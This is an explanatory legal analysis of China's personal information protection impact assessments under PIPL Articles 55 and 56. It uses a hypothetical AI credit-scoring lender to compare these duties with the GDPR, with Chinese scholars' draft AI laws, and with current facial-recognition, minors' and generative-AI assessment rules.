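# China's personal information impact assessments as a model for mandatory AI impact assessments

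## What Articles 55 and 56 require

Articles 55 and 56 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) require handlers to carry out a personal information protection impact assessment (PIPIA) before they begin certain kinds of processing. A PIPIA is a documented study of a planned use of data and its likely effects. A "handler" is whoever decides why and how to process information about identifiable people. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the PIPL, the country's general statute on personal data, on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November that year. It binds both companies and state bodies.

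Article 55 requires an assessment for automated decision-making, so this privacy rule matters to AI law. Since November 2021, a Chinese firm has had to assess the consequences in writing before using software to decide who gets a loan or a job interview, whether or not the software is called AI. Scholars have since drafted unofficial AI laws for China that propose comparable duties for AI products, and some commentators treat the 2021 rule as a model for those duties.

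### When a handler must assess

DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), an English translation of the statute, gives five triggers in Article 55:

- handling sensitive personal information
- using personal information for automated decision-making
- entrusting the handling to a contractor, passing the information to another handler, or disclosing it
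- sending personal information abroad
- any other handling that has a major influence on individuals

Any one of the conditions in Article 55 is enough to require an assessment. For example, a consumer lender with 400,000 applicants on file might train a machine-learning model on past borrowers' records to estimate each new applicant's probability of default from bank statements, income and repayment history. A program then approves the loan, refuses it or sets the interest rate. A cloud company hosts the system, and a partner bank that provides part of the money receives the applicants' files.

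Three triggers clearly apply to this lender. Article 28 defines sensitive information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Its examples include financial accounts, biometrics, health, location tracking and anything about children under 14. Training the model on old bank records uses such information, so the duty probably arises before the model scores anyone. A non-mandatory national standard, GB/T 45574-2025, has spelled out how to handle sensitive information since 1 November 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1*, 2025). The cloud contract and the transfers to the partner bank fall under the trigger for entrusting and sharing information. The export trigger applies only if the data leaves China, for example because a parent company keeps its servers overseas.

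Article 55 also covers automated decision-making, which Article 73 defines as using computer programs to analyse or assess people's behaviour, habits, interests, or their financial, health, credit or other status, and to make decisions. The definition does not depend on the technique, so a ten-line scorecard counts as much as a neural network. It also omits the word "solely", so a lender that has an employee click "confirm" under each score can't safely assume that it falls outside the definition. The law does not settle how much human involvement would take it outside.

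Only the last trigger, the catch-all, depends on how much the processing affects the individual. The other four apply however small the effect, and China Briefing's *Data Impact Assessment in China* (2024) concludes that almost every company in China will have to consider an assessment at some point. The catch-all is harder to apply than the others. Zhou, Wu and colleagues observe in *Recommendations for the Practice of Personal Information Protection Impact Assessment in China*, a 2024 conference paper from an automotive technology company, that firms have no measurable standard for what counts as a major influence. This hardly matters for the lender, which must do an assessment anyway.

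Article 24 requires handlers to ensure that automated decision-making is transparent and its results are fair, and bars them from treating people unreasonably differently in price or other terms of trade. Handlers that use automated decisions to push content or marketing must also offer a version not based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. When a decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a fully automated decision. So our lender may let the model turn people down, but it needs staff who can explain a refusal and reconsider it. It also needs to know why two similar applicants got different interest rates.

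### The three questions

Article 56 sets the minimum content of the assessment. The handler must examine whether the purpose and method of handling are lawful, legitimate and necessary; how the handling affects individuals and what security risks it creates; and whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and suited to the degree of risk.

For the lender, the first of these mostly concerns which data it uses. Bank statements are clearly relevant to whether someone will repay. A phone's location history might make the model slightly more accurate, but that is a weak case for necessity, because Article 6 limits collection to the smallest scope that serves the purpose. The lender must also show a legal basis, which for the bank records includes separate consent under Article 29.

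The strictness of this test depends heavily on who applies it. Zhou and colleagues note that the rules contain no criteria for compliance, and propose some. Under their proposal, processing counts as necessary if it meets any one of three conditions. One is that the company needs it to conduct its business, so almost any profitable data field would pass. But they insist that the handler should check lawfulness, legitimacy and necessity first, and should not go ahead if the processing fails on any of them, however low the security risk.

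Under effects and risks, the lender should describe what happens to a person the model wrongly refuses, whether some groups fare worse than others with the same finances, and what a thief could do with 400,000 sets of bank statements. Under safeguards, it should address each of these risks, with encryption and access limits for theft, and human review and comparison of refusal rates for wrongful or unequal refusals. Article 56 does not mention accuracy or bias tests, so an assessor could leave them out, although a careful one would derive them from the fairness rule in Article 24.

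### From data map to risk level

The PIPL sets out the questions an assessment must answer but prescribes no method. Firms mostly take their method from a recommended national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2020), numbered GB/T 39335-2020. The authorities issued it in November 2020, and it took effect in June 2021, five months before the law. The standard uses the older name "personal information security impact assessment" and divides the work into nine stages, from deciding whether an assessment is necessary to deciding how to release the report.

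The lender starts by appointing an assessor. The standard recommends a department independent of the team under assessment, usually legal, compliance or information security, and also allows outside firms. The assessors interview product managers and engineers, inspect contracts, logs and design documents, and test the security controls. If the lender intends to consult affected parties, the plan should cover that too.

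The assessors then draw up a data map, which records for each processing activity what information the lender collects, how sensitive it is, where it comes from, what the lender does with it and who else receives it. In our example, the map would show bank statements going from the app to the cloud host, a subset going into model training, the score going to the approval program, and the whole file going to the partner bank. The map helps the assessors spot unnecessary sharing, such as sending the whole file to the partner bank when it may need only the score.

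The assessors then rate the likelihood of a security incident, based on the network and technical protections, the processing flow, the people and third parties involved, and the scale and security history of the business. They separately rate the severity of the harm to individuals. Zhou and colleagues, who base their procedure on the standard, use four kinds of harm: loss of free choice, differential treatment, damage to reputation or mental stress, and damage to property.

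To combine the ratings, Zhou and colleagues propose a numerical scheme of their own. Each of the four likelihood factors gets a score *a* from 1 to 4, each of the four harms gets a score *b* from 1 to 4, and the assessor multiplies every pair and keeps the largest product:

$$y = \max_{i,j}\,(a_i \times b_j)$$

A result of 1 or 2 is low risk, 3 to 6 medium, 8 or 9 high, and 12 to 16 severe. Suppose the lender scores its likelihood factors 2, 3, 2 and 3, because it keeps too many statements for too long, and scores its harms 2 for free choice, 4 for differential treatment, 2 for reputation and 3 for property. The largest product is 3 × 4 = 12, a severe risk. Zhou and colleagues call for measures at the high and severe levels. If the lender deletes old statements and limits staff access, bringing every likelihood factor down to 2 or less, the result falls to 8, which is still high. If it also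 has people review refusals and corrects gaps in approval rates between groups, it might justify lowering differential treatment to 3, which would bring the result down to 6, a medium risk.

Because the method multiplies every factor's likelihood score by every harm's severity score, the largest of the sixteen products is always the highest likelihood score times the highest severity score, even when that factor has nothing to do with that harm. An insecure network raises the rating for discrimination, although hackers don't cause the discrimination. The lender in the example lowered its rating from 12 to 8 by deleting files, which did nothing for an applicant whom the model treats unfairly.

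The standard ties likelihood to security incidents such as theft, leaks, tampering and abuse, but a biased credit model harms people while working as intended. The standard's list of harms does include differential treatment, and DigiChina's *Principles and Criteria from China's Draft Privacy Impact Assessment Guide* (2018) found that the 2018 draft already gave heavy weight to discrimination and effects on credit scores. An assessor can therefore record the harm from a biased model but will find its likelihood hard to rate.

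Financial firms use the standard. *Practice of Personal Information Security Impact Assessment Standard Application in Payment Business* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the card network China UnionPay based its assessment system on it. The system covers clearing, QR-code payments and payments without a card, and it rates effects on customers' choice, property and fair treatment.

No revised edition of GB/T 39335 appears to have come out since 2020. The related general specification, GB/T 35273, is under revision. In *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*, Li and Zhou (2026) report that the draft, dated 17 June 2026, adds AI governance requirements but remains non-binding. According to Conventus Law, the draft also renames the "security" impact assessment, one of several changes that align its terms with the PIPL.

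### What happens to the report

The lender usually keeps the report in its own files. Article 56 requires the handler to retain the report and the records of the processing for at least three years, but no provision of the PIPL obliges it to publish the report or send it to a regulator. Many loans last longer than three years, and a borrower who challenges a refusal or an interest rate after that time may find that the lender has lawfully discarded the assessment.

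Regulators can still obtain the report, because Article 63 lets them inspect and copy a handler's records. The standard envisages regulators asking for the report when they handle complaints or investigate incidents, and using it as evidence. Article 54 also requires regular compliance audits. Han Kun's *Checklist for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits for Small-Scale Personal Information Processors* (April 2026), an English version of the audit form for small firms, has the auditor check whether the firm did an assessment before making automated decisions, processing sensitive data, entrusting data processing to others or sharing data. The auditor can answer compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. The form has separate items on fairness and transparency, but none on the quality of the assessment.

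Civil liability gives the lender another reason to do the assessment properly. Under Article 69, a handler that harms someone must pay compensation unless it can prove it was not at fault. A thorough report doesn't excuse the lender, but without one it would struggle to show that it took care.

Article 66 punishes failure to fulfil the law's protective duties, so skipping the assessment is a breach even if no data leaks. The authorities can order correction, confiscate unlawful income and suspend the offending app. A handler that refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, and the responsible individuals face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. In serious cases, the maximum fine for the firm rises to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, and it may lose its business licence. The individuals then face fines of up to 1 million yuan and a possible ban from management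 posts.

### Small lenders and large ones

In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of personal information and online AI services, began to adjust these duties to the size of the handler. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued simplified rules for small handlers on 22 July, which have been in force since 1 September. The rules cover handlers with information on fewer than 100,000 people. CMS (2026) explains that this count excludes people whose data the handler has lawfully deleted.

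These firms must still do the assessment, but the duty is lighter. Reed Smith's *China simplifies compliance for small-scale personal information handlers* (2026) reports that they can fill in a template instead of writing a report, and that a merchant on an online platform can rely on the platform's own assessment if it covers the merchant's processing. Penalties are lighter for minor violations that the firm corrects promptly. CMS stresses that the rules change how small handlers comply, and that obligations for sensitive information still apply in full. Our lender, with 400,000 applicants, is too big to benefit. A start-up with 60,000 could use the template, but it would still have to do the assessment because it handles bank records and automates its decisions.

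On 7 August 2026, the CAC published draft rules for designated handlers with data on 10 million people or more. According to Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), these handlers would need formal policies on impact assessments and a supervisory committee of at least seven members, two-thirds of them outsiders. The rules could well apply to a national online lender.

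### The European counterpart

The closest foreign equivalent to China's assessment is the data protection impact assessment in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 35 of the GDPR covers the assessment, and Article 36 covers the duty to consult the regulator.

| | PIPL Articles 55 and 56 | GDPR Articles 35 and 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Five kinds of handling; only the catch-all depends on the size of the effect | Processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms |
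| Required content | Lawfulness, legitimacy and necessity; effects and security risks; fit of the safeguards | Description of the processing and its purposes; necessity and proportionality; risks to rights and freedoms; planned measures |
| Views of the people affected | No duty to ask | The firm seeks them where appropriate |
| If high risk remains | No duty to consult | The firm must consult the regulator before it starts |
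| Highest fine for skipping it | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The GDPR always requires an assessment in three cases: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of special categories of data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators add their own lists. The lender would have to do an assessment in both systems, and *On EU's Data Protection Impact Assessment System and Its Reference to China* (Xiao and Zhang, 2022) gives a bank that screens customers against a credit database as a typical European case. The systems differ in trivial cases. A shop whose software picks which customers receive a coupon makes automated decisions as Chinese law defines them, but in Europe its processing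 would probably not count as high-risk.

The European text is somewhat more demanding on content, since it requires a systematic description of the processing and an assessment of its proportionality as well as its necessity. Xiao and Zhang read the Chinese method as concentrating on what happens to people after a leak, and the European one as concentrating on protecting their rights more generally. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators, explains its own assessment template in EDPB (2026). The template covers the effects of the processing itself under necessity and proportionality, and the effects of accidents and unlawful or abnormal events under risk. A biased credit model would fit under necessity and proportionality, so it would not have to be treated as a security incident.

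The largest gap is that Articles 55 and 56 do not require firms to consult the regulator. A European firm must do so before it begins processing if its assessment shows that high risk would remain despite its safeguards. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and six more in complex cases. In a 2020 journal article, reissued in translation as *Data Protection Impact Assessment System* (2023), Cui and Xu of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications argued that the coming PIPL should make the assessment compulsory and require firms that could not reduce the risk to consult the authorities first.

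China adopted the impact assessment but not the duty of prior consultation, which appears neither in Articles 55 and 56 nor elsewhere in the statute. The closest provision is Article 64, which lets authorities summon the firm's head for a talk or require an outside audit, but only after they discover relatively large risks or learn of a security incident. Xiao and Zhang, writing after the law took effect, also found no duty of prior consultation and recommended adding one.

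The PIPL does sometimes require a regulator's approval for one activity, the export of data. Under the thresholds in Han Kun's checklist, a firm that has sent sensitive information on more than 10,000 people abroad since 1 January must pass a security assessment organised by the CAC. The lender would need that clearance to move its applicants' bank records to servers in Singapore, but it needs only its own report to use the model to decide all 400,000 applications inside China.

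## How the scholars' draft AI laws use prior assessment

The PIPL covers software only if it handles information about identifiable people, so it covers a credit model but usually not software that balances a power grid. Two groups of Chinese scholars have drafted general AI laws, which have no legal force. Both drafts would require developers and providers to assess AI products whether or not the products use personal data.

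### Who wrote the drafts

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, wrote the first draft. Zhou Hui, deputy director of CASS's office for cyber and information law, led the team. The team released version 1.0 of its Model Law on 15 August 2023, a few months after China's government, the State Council, announced that it would work towards an AI law. The English text is DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation organised by Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety. Webster and Zhou write in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* that the drafters offered it as a reference for legislative work and expected to revise it.

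A separate group followed with *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) on 16 March 2024. Its seven drafters come from six universities and a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. One of them, Zhang Linghan, teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists this 2024 Scholars' Draft as proposed and not enacted (*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, 2024).

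Some of these scholars have official connections. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that government advisers on AI legislation helped write version 2.0 of the CASS text. The eventual law may still differ from it, as happened with the PIPL. In the early 2000s a government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on a personal information law. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled. By the time it resumed in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed too much for the draft to be usable. Webster and Zhou report that little of it is visible in the 2021 statute.

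Wang, Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. They hold that experts substantially shaped the PIPL, and they too cite an interview with Zhou Hanhua. Both accounts can be right, because scholars can influence a law through advice even if none of their wording survives. But all five authors' names appear among the creators of version 3.0 of the CASS Model Law, so they aren't neutral about how much such drafts matter. The drafts are much better evidence of what some influential scholars want than of what a future statute will contain.

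### How the CASS Model Law divides the work

Version 1.0 of the CASS Model Law uses the term "security assessment" and has no article on "impact assessment". "Security" here translates the Chinese word *anquan*, which also means safety. The draft spreads the work of a PIPIA across several articles.

Article 33 requires developers and providers to test AI for security before putting it into use or on the market. The article ties this testing to network data risks, so the testing is narrower than an assessment of how the product affects people.

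Article 38 comes closest to a PIPIA. Before and during a product's use, the provider must identify and evaluate its risks and take reasonable measures to control them. It must keep the records for at least three years, the same period as under the PIPL. The developer has a matching duty from design and data collection through training and testing, and must also share its risk records with the provider, subject to trade secret protection.

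If a software company built the credit model from the previous section and the lender offered it to the public in a loan app, the software company would identify the risks in its training data and pass on its findings. The lender would evaluate the model's effects on its own applicants. Qiheng Chen, who contributed to the forum that Webster and Zhou present, welcomed this division because it would stop developers from using contract terms or trade secrets to escape responsibility. But the drafting is a little careless, because the paragraph on developers ends by repeating that *providers* must keep records for three years, so developers have no explicit duty to keep their own.

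Articles 39 and 40, each one sentence long, require security assessments and ethics reviews "in accordance with relevant national regulations", so their content depends entirely on other rules. Article 46 also requires the provider to audit, at least once every two years, whether its input data, algorithms, models and outputs comply with the law. This audit mostly checks past conduct, whereas Article 38 requires the provider to look ahead.

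None of these articles lists the questions an assessor must answer. Article 37 separately requires developers and providers to prevent harmful bias, but it doesn't require them to put their analysis in writing. A lender could therefore write a risk evaluation about hacking and system failures, never compare refusal rates between groups, and still argue that it had complied with Article 38.

The penalties are also uneven. Article 61 sets fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue for serious breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but not for breaches of Article 33, which covers pre-release testing. The omission may be a numbering error, since Article 63 punishes work without a permit as a breach of "Article 32", although the permit rule is in Article 24.

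### Permit first or file afterwards

The draft provides for a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a government permit, and whether a product is on the list determines when the regulator receives its assessment. A proposed national AI regulator would write the list. Under Article 23, it would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. Like the PIPIA standard, these criteria are weakened by their focus on security incidents. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the forum, warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology.

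Anyone who wants to develop or provide a listed product must first get a permit. This control is earlier and stricter than anything in Articles 55 and 56 of the PIPL. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. Its application must include a security assessment report and evidence of its systems for quality management, risk management and ethics review. The regulator does a preliminary review within 10 working days. If the papers are complete, it must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, though it can extend this by 10 days, and it must give written reasons for a refusal. If a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users later changes the risk, the permit holder must apply again.

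The draft gives no guidance on how a developer could write the report before it begins development. The developer would presumably have to assess a design or a plan.

Providers of unlisted products don't need permission, but Article 44 requires them to file a security self-assessment report within 10 working days of launch, along with basic facts about the product, including its area of application and types of algorithm. If the file is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register it and issue a number. The draft doesn't require the regulator to judge whether the self-assessment is adequate.

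So if the lender's model is not on the list, the lender must still evaluate the risks before launch, but it has two weeks after launch to send the regulator anything, and may then wait another six weeks for a filing number. It can use the model to decide loans throughout, so the regulator would learn about a badly designed model only after it had begun refusing applicants.

Version 2.0, which the team unveiled on 16 April 2024, reduces the number of firms that have to file. Zhou Hui explains the change in *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays that also includes contributions from six of the seven drafters of the rival text. He describes permits as supervision in advance and filing as supervision after the fact. Only providers above a certain number of users would have to file, and firms that only develop AI would be exempt. Zhou Hui wants to control the main risks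 without burdening every company, and he worries that unclear risk categories would disrupt business plans. He still lists ethics review and security review among the general duties of developers and providers.

The published summary of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) likewise describes permits and filing based on the negative list. Global Times' report on the launch, *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), focused on open-source AI and intellectual property rather than assessment.

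Yang (2025), in *让知产力绽放新质生产力|智能向善的新解法*, reports that version 3.0 of the Model AI Law came out on 29 March 2025 and a multilingual edition followed on 28 June. According to the summary of that edition by Zhou, Cao and colleagues in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the draft keeps the negative list, extends ethics review across the whole life of an AI system, and proposes third-party evaluation to support small and medium-sized firms. Despite its name, the new "policy adaptability assessment" applies to laws and policies, checking whether they still suit the technology. The summary does not mention a unified assessment like the one in the PIPL.

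### Article 42 of the 2024 Scholars' Draft

The 2024 Scholars' Draft is much closer to the PIPL. Article 42 requires developers and providers to carry out a "security risk assessment" before they provide a product or service. The assessment must cover four matters:

- whether there is potential bias or discrimination
- the effects on the public interest and on individuals' rights and interests, and the security risks
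- whether the firm has carried out an ethics review as the law requires
- whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and suited to the level of risk

The firm can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. It must repeat the assessment if the product changes significantly, and keep the report and related records for at least three years. It usually doesn't have to send the report to anyone, although Article 65 would let regulators inspect and copy its records.

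Stricter rules apply to "critical AI". Under Article 50, this category includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity, and foundation models above an unspecified level of computing power, parameters and use. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Article 54 requires developers and providers of critical AI to assess it at least once a year, fix problems promptly and report to the regulator. Article 62 adds regular assessments and random inspections by the state.

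The lender's model might not count as critical AI, because a refused loan harms someone's finances, and it's debatable whether financial harm affects a personal right of the same kind as life, freedom or dignity. If the model isn't critical, the lender keeps the assessment in its own files, as it does with a PIPIA now.

Article 77 separately requires developers of general-purpose AI to conduct regular safety assessments and report the results to the regulator. The draft defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields. On a plain reading, this definition would include today's leading chatbots, although the translation uses the abbreviation "AGI", which usually refers to something more advanced.

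The draft has no negative list and leaves any permit requirement to other laws. Article 42 applies to ordinary AI as well as critical AI, from before its launch. Wang and colleagues say that compliance obligations begin only when the authorities designate an AI system as critical, but this is true only of the extra duties. The exceptions are in Article 95, which excludes scientific research, free and open-source AI, and personal or household use, and leaves military AI to separate rules. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, explains in Yang and colleagues that without the research exception, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments.

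The table compares the two drafts with the PIPL.

| | PIPL Articles 55 and 56 | CASS Model Law 1.0 | 2024 Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Five kinds of handling of personal information | Any AI product or service; stricter rules for the negative list | Any AI product or service outside the exclusions; stricter rules for critical AI |
| Who assesses | The handler | The provider, with records from the developer, which manages risks at its own stage | The developer and provider, or a third party they hire |
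| When | Before the handling begins | Before and during use; for listed products, also before the permit application | Before provision |
| Questions | Lawful, legitimate and necessary purpose and method; effects on individuals and security risks; fit of the safeguards | No fixed list | Bias; effects on the public interest and individuals, and security risks; ethics review; fit of the safeguards |
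| Repetition | No express duty to repeat | Continuing risk evaluation; audit every two years; new permit if the risk changes | After significant change; at least yearly for critical AI |
| Who receives the report | Nobody automatically | The regulator: before the permit for listed products, within 10 working days of launch for others | Nobody automatically; for critical AI, the firm reports to the regulator |
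| Retention | At least three years | At least three years for risk records | At least three years |

### What Article 42 adds and drops

The most useful addition is the question about bias, which is only implicit in the PIPL's list. Article 42 puts it first, so a lender that never compared refusal rates across groups would have an obvious gap in its report. But the draft doesn't define bias or set a test for it, so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

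The public interest item is also new. If several lenders used similar models and all stopped lending in one poor district, local businesses would suffer even if each refusal looked reasonable. A PIPIA could easily miss this harm because it focuses on the individuals whose data the lender handles. The ethics item adds less, because the assessor only has to check whether the firm has done any review the law requires.

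Article 42 drops the first question in Article 56 of the PIPL, on whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary. This is a serious loss because the question requires a firm to justify using the data at all before it turns to risks and safeguards. Without it, a lender could show that its model was secure and reasonably fair but never have to explain why it needed applicants' location histories.

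Parts of the test appear elsewhere in the draft. Article 34 bars developers and providers from collecting non-essential personal information, and Article 74 requires a specific purpose and sufficient necessity for the use of biometric data. But the firm doesn't have to address these rules in its Article 42 report. If the draft became law alongside the PIPL, the lender would still have to assess necessity in its PIPIA, but the operator of an AI system that used no personal data would not have to assess it under either law.

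The duty also falls on different organisations, with the PIPL putting it on the handler and Article 42 on the developer and provider. A bank that buys a scoring tool and runs it on its applicants might be only a "user" under the 2024 draft. The vendor would then have to assess the tool, perhaps without knowing much about the bank's customers. The bank would still have to carry out a PIPIA, so in this case the two assessments would complement each other.

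### Did the drafters copy the PIPL?

The two laws are worded very similarly. The last item in Article 42, on whether safeguards are lawful, effective and suited to the risk, is almost identical to the last item in Article 56 of the PIPL. Both laws list effects on individuals together with security risks, and both require firms to keep the report and related records for at least three years.

The 2024 draft also resembles the PIPL outside its assessment rules. Article 34 restricts the use of AI to analyse people's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, a description that closely follows the PIPL's definition of automated decision-making. The maximum fine, 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, is the same in both. It seems unlikely that the drafters arrived at all of this independently, though they could have taken some of the language from another law or an earlier draft.

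In the essays by Yang and colleagues, Yang Jianjun wants an AI law to be consistent with the PIPL and other digital laws. Han Xuzhi cites the PIPL's exemption for household affairs as a precedent for the one in the AI draft. Zheng Zhifeng argues more generally that an AI law should bring together what has worked in existing digital legislation. None of the three names the PIPL's Articles 55 and 56 as the source of the AI draft's Article 42, so the evidence for a link is the similarity between the texts.

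For companies, the overlap between assessments matters more than their origin. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird who commented on the CASS draft in the forum, thought that firms could fold some of its duties into their existing compliance work by conducting "multi-purpose impact assessments". He expected more trouble from overlapping filings and security assessments, and from having to match the PIPL's roles to those of developer and provider. Cheng Ying, who helped draft the 2024 text, reports that companies already struggle to tell where the assessment of large models ends and ethics review begins. She wants the AI law to set up a single system for both.

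## Which AI assessments Chinese law already demands

As of early December 2026, China still has no general AI law, and the government has not published a draft of one. But several narrower rules already require firms to assess AI. Some of these assessments cover how a system affects people, others whether it is secure and produces acceptable content, and the newest whether a project is ethical.

### Where the AI law stands

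On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the promise, noted that China had no unified national AI statute.

The State Council's 2026 legislative plan includes accelerating comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). But the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) decides which bills it takes up. Its own plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for further reading and 19 for a first reading, and AI is in neither group. AI appears only among the preparatory projects, which officials are to research and draft, with deliberation to follow if circumstances allow.

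Xinhua's notice (2026) of the Standing Committee's 2 to 6 November session lists no AI bill on the proposed agenda either. The only AI item is an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. The PIPL passed ten months after its first reading. At that pace, a bill introduced in January 2027 would pass around November 2027.

The legal directory Chambers describes recent legislative work as moving away from a standalone AI law. The 2026 government plan and Wang's promise suggest that such a law is under consideration again, though officials still want narrower rules too. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at CASS, argues in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that China should regulate particular fields first and unify the rules when conditions are right, because AI uses vary so much that a general law written too early would consist of empty principles.

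Zhi also wants the state to move algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law over the next three to five years. If legislators agree, the future AI law may be based more on those procedures than on the PIPIA.

In October 2025, the NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, build computing power and training data resources, improve ethical norms, and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision", according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

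The article assigns all of these tasks to the state. It doesn't require any company to assess an AI system, or specify what an assessment must contain, when it is due or who receives it. Regulators could cite the article as a basis for more detailed rules, but a company can't breach it by launching a model without an assessment.

### Effects on people: face scans and children

The most direct extension of the PIPIA to AI is in the Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications, which the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in March 2025 and which took effect on 1 June that year. If our lender wants to scan applicants' faces in the app to check them against their identity cards, it must do a PIPIA first. Article 9 keeps the questions of Article 56 of the PIPL and adds some detail. The assessor must check whether the steps to reduce harm to individuals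 work, and consider the risk that someone leaks, alters, destroys, steals, sells or misuses the facial data. Other articles make the necessity test stricter. Article 4, in CSET's translation of the Measures, requires a specific purpose, "sufficient necessity" and the method with the least impact on individuals. Article 10 adds that face scans can't be the only way to verify someone if another technique would achieve the same purpose. An honest assessor would therefore have to ask whether a bank card check or a text message would do. If so, the lender would need to offer that option to applicants who refuse the scan.

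If the lender relies on separate consent for the scan, a 2022 national standard gives some guidance on what counts. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* explains that, under the standard, people consent by actively cooperating, such as by looking straight at the device. Just walking into an area with cameras may not be enough. The lender's app would probably meet the standard, but a shop that scans everyone at the door might not.

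Still, Article 9 doesn't mention error rates. A face scanner that rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones would harm them even if no data leaked, and the assessor would have to consider that harm under effects on individuals, as with the biased credit model.

The measures improve on the PIPL by requiring a new assessment when the purpose or method of processing changes or after a major security incident, and by requiring some handlers to send the report to a regulator. A handler that stores facial information on 100,000 people must file with the provincial CAC office or a higher one within 30 working days of reaching that number. *China Releases Its First Security Management Measures*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the filing must include the assessment report, the purpose and method of processing, the amount of data and the operating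 procedures. SESEC warns that regulators will reject ambiguous filings.

If the lender keeps face data on all 400,000 applicants, the CAC will receive the lender's assessment of the face scan, but it won't automatically receive the assessment of the credit model, which probably matters more to the applicants. The deadline runs from the day the lender stores the 100,000th person's data, so the face scan will have been in use for some time before anyone at the CAC reads the assessment.

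The measures also leave a gap at the development stage, because they exclude facial data that firms process within China for research or to train algorithms. China Development Brief's *Security Management Measures Concerning the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* overstates the requirement by placing the assessment before the development of any facial recognition system. The PIPL still requires a firm that trains a face-matching model to conduct a PIPIA, because biometric data is sensitive, but the firm does not have the extra filing duty.

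The other assessment of effects on people concerns children. Article 20 of the State Council's Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, in force since 1 January 2024, applies to online platforms with a very large number of users under 18 or a significant influence on them. These platforms must consider children's physical and mental development when they design, develop and run their services, and must carry out regular impact assessments on the protection of minors online.

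An AI tutoring platform with millions of pupils would come under this rule. Its assessor should look at whether the tutor gives children wrong or frightening answers, or keeps them online past midnight, even if the platform handles their data perfectly. This makes the assessment better suited to AI than the PIPIA, which starts from the handling of personal information. It is otherwise less exact. Article 20 does not list questions to answer or require the platform to send the assessment to a regulator. The platform must publish an annual report on its protection of minors, but that report might not include the assessment.

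### Security and content: generative AI

The main check on chatbots and image generators is a security assessment combined with a filing. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require both from providers whose public services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older internet rules and describes services that let people express opinions or could move them to act together. Regulators read it broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The measures do not apply to a company that uses a model only for its own staff.

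The lender's credit model is therefore exempt, because it generates a score rather than content for the public. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions in the loan app is probably not exempt.

The provider tests the model first, usually against GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard on the basic security of generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, plus separate sets of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer.

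| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
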